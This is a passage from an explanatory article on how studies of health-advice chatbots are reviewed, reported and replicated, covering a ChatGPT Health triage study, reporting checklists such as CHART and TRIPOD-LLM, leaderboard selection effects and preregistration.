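Reviewers can introduce weak ideas as well as remove them. Reviewer 1 suggested that the chatbot did worst at the extremes of urgency because such cases are rare in its training data. The team adopted this as a possible explanation and described a tendency to choose the middle of the scale as a dominant failure. The team's new results fit this account poorly, because the textbook emergencies were also at the most urgent end of the scale and the chatbot got all 128 right.

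None of the three reviewers questioned whether the asthma patient definitely needed the emergency department, asked the team to run each message more than once, or asked which version of the model had answered.

### Open replication

The team released its messages, the chatbot's responses and its analysis code, so other researchers could check the study without asking permission. An outside team posted a first re-test on 13 March 2026, weeks after the study appeared. The current version, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dates from 21 October.

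Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the first three versions of their paper a bolder title, which said that format, "not model capability", drives triage failure. In those versions, they argued that natural interaction "rescues" triage. They then ran a fuller test on the original study's 60 vignettes, and patient-style messages with free-text answers did slightly worse than the original prompt. They wrote that their earlier framing was not supported as a general claim. In the new title, they changed "not" to "not only" and "drives triage failure" to "shapes measured triage failure".

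The team gives three reasons why its two studies disagreed. The first study used 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Its patient-style messages left out measurements such as test results, whereas the second study kept all the facts. The first study also removed the hidden instructions and the answer format at the same time, so nobody could tell which change mattered.

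The team considers scoring the most important reason, because LLM judges can lose information when they convert a free-text answer to the four-level scale.

Reviewers would probably have objected to parts of the replication too. Its main significance tests treat answers about the same patient as independent, which is close to Reviewer 3's complaint about the original study. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this and plan a better analysis for the journal version. A single physician, also a co-author, checked the rewritten messages. The team also had to collect 77 of its 2,520 responses again five months after the rest, when the models could have changed.

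*Nature Medicine*'s reviewers noted the small number of emergencies before publication, but the headline figure stayed in the paper. Fraile Navarro and colleagues changed their headline, but it took seven months, and someone who had cited the March version might never see the October one. Readers can trace what happened in both cases through the public record. The replication team has released its own prompts, responses and scores, so another group could redo the analysis now.

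### What reporting guidelines require

Peer reviewers can only judge what authors report. A reporting guideline is a checklist of what a paper must state, and journals often ask authors to submit a completed copy with the manuscript. Three of these guidelines are especially relevant to chatbot studies.

| | STROBE | CHART | TRIPOD-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written for | Observational studies of people | Studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence | Studies that develop or test language models in health care |
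| First published | 2007 | 2025 | 2024 |
| Length | 22 items | 12 items with 39 subitems | 19 items with 50 subitems |
| Examples of what authors state | How they chose participants, measured outcomes, set the sample size and dealt with bias | Model version, prompts, dates of testing, reference standard and who scored the answers | Data sources, model details, prompts, settings and availability of code |

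According to *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, 18 of the 22 STROBE items apply to all observational studies. The other four differ between cross-sectional studies, cohort studies (which follow people over time) and case-control studies (which compare people who have a disease with people who don't). *The Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE) Statement* explains that readers always need to know what researchers planned, did and found. This applies equally to chatbot studies, but STROBE has no items on prompts or model versions.

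CHART fills that gap. To develop it, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025, *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*) began with the review of 137 chatbot studies described earlier and drew up 120 possible items. They invited 1,043 people to vote on the items in two rounds, and the 531 who took part in both saw the first results before voting again. A panel of 48 specialists and patients settled the final wording over 12 hours of meetings, and researchers tried out the draft on published papers.

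Under the CHART guideline, researchers report the exact date, city and country of testing, and whether they started a new chat for each question. They publish their prompts and all of the chatbot's responses. They also explain where the prompts came from, how they chose the sample size, and whether the people scoring the answers knew which chatbot had written them. Other guidelines cover randomised trials.

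Because chatbots change quickly, a core group planned to meet every six months until 2026 to decide whether CHART needed revising. CHART also has many alternatives. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* found 27 AI-specific guidelines and checklists for health research published between 2020 and 2025.

### Whether authors follow them

STROBE's record suggests that publishing a guideline is not enough to ensure complete reporting. Eleven years after its release, papers in four leading occupational health journals reported about 63% of its items and subitems, according to *Quality of observational studies in prestigious journals of occupational medicine and health*.

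It is also hard to show that a guideline caused an improvement. *Impact of STROBE Statement Publication on Quality of Observational Study Reporting* examined dermatology papers from 2004 to 2010 with an interrupted time series, the design described earlier for chatbot updates. Reporting improved over those years, so a simple before-and-after comparison could have made STROBE look responsible. Once the researchers accounted for the existing trend, they found no clear effect of STROBE in its first three years.

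The best evidence on TRIPOD-LLM comes from radiology. Suh and colleagues found that 51.6% of studies gave their full prompts before the guideline came out, compared with 30.3% afterwards. This decline was the only difference that remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The guideline was probably too recent to have caused it. More of the later papers gave example prompts instead of the full set.

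*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied TRIPOD-LLM to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Most explained their background and aims adequately, but they often left out details of their data and prompts, and few shared code. Another team would need those details and the code to repeat the work.

CHART is newer, and individual papers show that at least some researchers use it while planning a study. In their study of visual field defects, Li and colleagues followed its recommendations by recording model names, access routes and test dates as they worked, which is better than reconstructing them afterwards.

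### Why a fully reported study can still mislead

Complete reporting is necessary for rigorous research but does not guarantee it, as *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles* points out. For example, *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of parents' questions about vitamin D, followed CHART and reported its methods in unusual detail, but it put each of its 44 questions to the five chatbots only once. Five health professionals scored the 220 answers and judged 20 (9.1%) unsafe.

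With every question, the researchers also told the chatbot to "clearly state when medical evaluation or urgent care is needed". They rated an answer unsafe if, among other reasons, it left out urgent-care advice for emergency symptoms, so they were reminding the chatbots to include something they would be scored on. Few parents would add such an instruction, so the chatbots may be less safe in ordinary use than the 9.1% suggests. Readers can spot the problem because the team published the prompt, but the prompt still affected the result.

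Only one of the 44 questions was classed as emergency care. The team did not record whether it used free or paid accounts, or whether the chatbots' memory was on. CHART has no specific item for either detail, so authors can complete the checklist without reporting either.

In another example, the ChatGPT Health team cited TRIPOD-LLM in its reply about prompts and stated that it had used one prompt template and tested no alternatives. This honest reporting tells readers which check is missing. The later replication showed that testing alternative prompts mattered.

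A reader may learn even less from a completed form than from the paper. One *CHART Checklist* posted with a manuscript gives a page number for nearly every item. The entry for whether the raters knew which chatbot they were scoring is "8". An editor who looks only at the form learns that page 8 covers the subject, but not whether the raters were blinded.

Readers need a different kind of tool to judge whether a study's design is sound. Critical appraisal tools help them assess its strengths and weaknesses, while risk-of-bias tools focus on flaws that could push the result in one direction. In *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies*, Cabello, Ruiz Garcia and colleagues (2025) searched for all such tools up to April 2024 and found 26 reporting guides, 16 critical appraisal tools, two tools for study quality and two for risk of bias.

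Most of these tools were not written for chatbots. Huo and colleagues state that no quality appraisal tool exists for studies of chatbot health advice, and that CHART is not meant to be one. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a study of mouth ulcers, states that the researchers completed the CHART checklist to make their reporting more transparent and did not treat it as validation of their methods.

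### Checklists and benchmark reviews in machine learning

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also requires a checklist with every paper and rejects submissions that lack it. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable to questions about topics such as limitations, code and error bars, and briefly justify their answers. This is more informative than a list of page numbers, but it has the same limit, because authors can meet the requirement by truthfully answering no and explaining why, without fixing the study.

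Reviews of benchmarks suggest that important omissions are still common. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Some of the papers were not subject to the NeurIPS checklist, so the figure doesn't measure compliance with it. But many papers ranked models without reporting whether the differences could be due to chance, which a clinical reviewer would probably have asked about. Reviewer 3 of the ChatGPT Health study asked for this information for every comparison in the results.

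Other reviews examine whether benchmarks measure anything useful. The ChatGPT Health team cited one of them, Gong and colleagues' 2025 review of 39 medical benchmarks, in its reply to Reviewer 3. According to the *Peer Review File*, models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests of practice. The team called this a gap of 39 to 45 percentage points between "benchmark and real-world performance".

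That description is wrong in two ways. Both sets of scores come from benchmarks, so neither measures real-world performance. The stated gap also uses only the lowest practice score. With the highest, the gap would be 15 to 21 points. Reviewer 3 did not comment on either error in the second round. Reviewers have limited time and may check a reply to an objection less closely than the original manuscript.

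### Conflicts of interest and incentives

Journals and conferences ask authors to disclose financial interests, and CHART includes separate items for conflicts and funding. This matters for studies such as the evaluations of OpenEvidence and Ash described earlier, in which the companies helped test their own products. Disclosure gives readers a reason to look closely at the choice of questions and comparisons, but it doesn't remove the company's influence over those choices.

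Researchers can also have a non-financial stake in a result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues declare no competing interests, but they had already published a strong claim about format when they ran their second study. They reported the reversal, which counts in their favour, but reviewers outside the team would still be better placed to judge whether the revised claim is narrow enough.

In machine learning, a high rank on a public leaderboard can bring a company attention and customers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4. If a company publishes only its best score, luck will inflate that score, as in the earlier example of a developer choosing among 20 versions of a chatbot.

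Clinical researchers have more reason to produce journal articles, and a chatbot study is easy to adapt to a new disease. Besides the studies of vitamin D and mouth ulcers, closely related designs appear in these papers:

- *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*
- *Safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality, and readability of publicly accessible LLM-based chatbots*, on brain injury and concussion
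- *Evaluation of generative AI-driven chatbots as sources of consumer health information*, on hand, foot and mouth disease
- *A comparative cross-sectional evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented bacterial vaginosis*
- *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, on painful diabetic nerve damage

All seven studies scored safety, accuracy and readability, and most compared exactly five chatbots. Seven papers are too few to establish how common this template is, and their similarity doesn't explain why the work was done. Researchers can learn a standard method quickly, and readers know what to expect from it. But each new paper mainly applies the method to another disease. Few clinics would choose a chatbot for its answers about a single condition, and asking another set of questions once does little to show whether the answers are stable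 or whether patients act on them.

Authors often state such limits. The bacterial vaginosis paper says that its findings do not establish stable rankings, equivalent safety or real-world safety. Testing for these requires longer and more expensive studies, which produce fewer papers for the same effort.

### Preregistration

Preregistration can limit the effect of incentives. Researchers publish their questions, main outcome and analysis plan before they collect data. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed the plan after looking at the results.

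The vitamin D study shows why this would help. Shi and colleagues used 13 measures, six of them readability formulas, and described safety, accuracy, empathy, information quality and readability as primary outcomes. ChatGPT scored highest for accuracy, DeepSeek and Doubao tied for first on empathy, and Gemini scored best for reading ease, so four of the five chatbots came first or joint first on at least one measure. Shi and colleagues reported all the measures and did not declare an overall winner, but another team with the same data could have put its preferred result in the title. A registered plan with one main outcome would have made that harder.

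Some chatbot researchers set their rules in advance without registering them. The bacterial vaginosis study reports that its criteria and statistical methods were fixed before formal scoring, but it had no registered protocol. The ChatGPT Health team described eight of its tests as pre-specified, and its published replies to reviewers mention no registered plan. Readers have to take such statements on trust. Huo and colleagues, Suh and colleagues, and Cabello and colleagues all registered protocols for their reviews. CHART calls for a protocol but does not specify that it must be registered before testing.

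A benchmark gives some of the same protection because its questions and scoring rule exist before a new model is tested. But a company can still choose which benchmarks to report or try many variants as Meta did.

Preregistration also does not improve a weak design. If the ChatGPT Health team had registered its plan, the plan would have contained the same two emergency conditions and the same forced letters. In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan before the researchers collect any data, and the journal agrees in principle to publish the results whatever they are. Reviewer 3 could then have asked for more emergencies and a free-text comparison while the team was still designing the test.

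The obstacle is time, since the team began testing two days after OpenAI launched the product. Researchers could instead have a general protocol reviewed in advance, with the cases, formats and scoring rules already settled, and apply it to the next health chatbot on the day it comes out.
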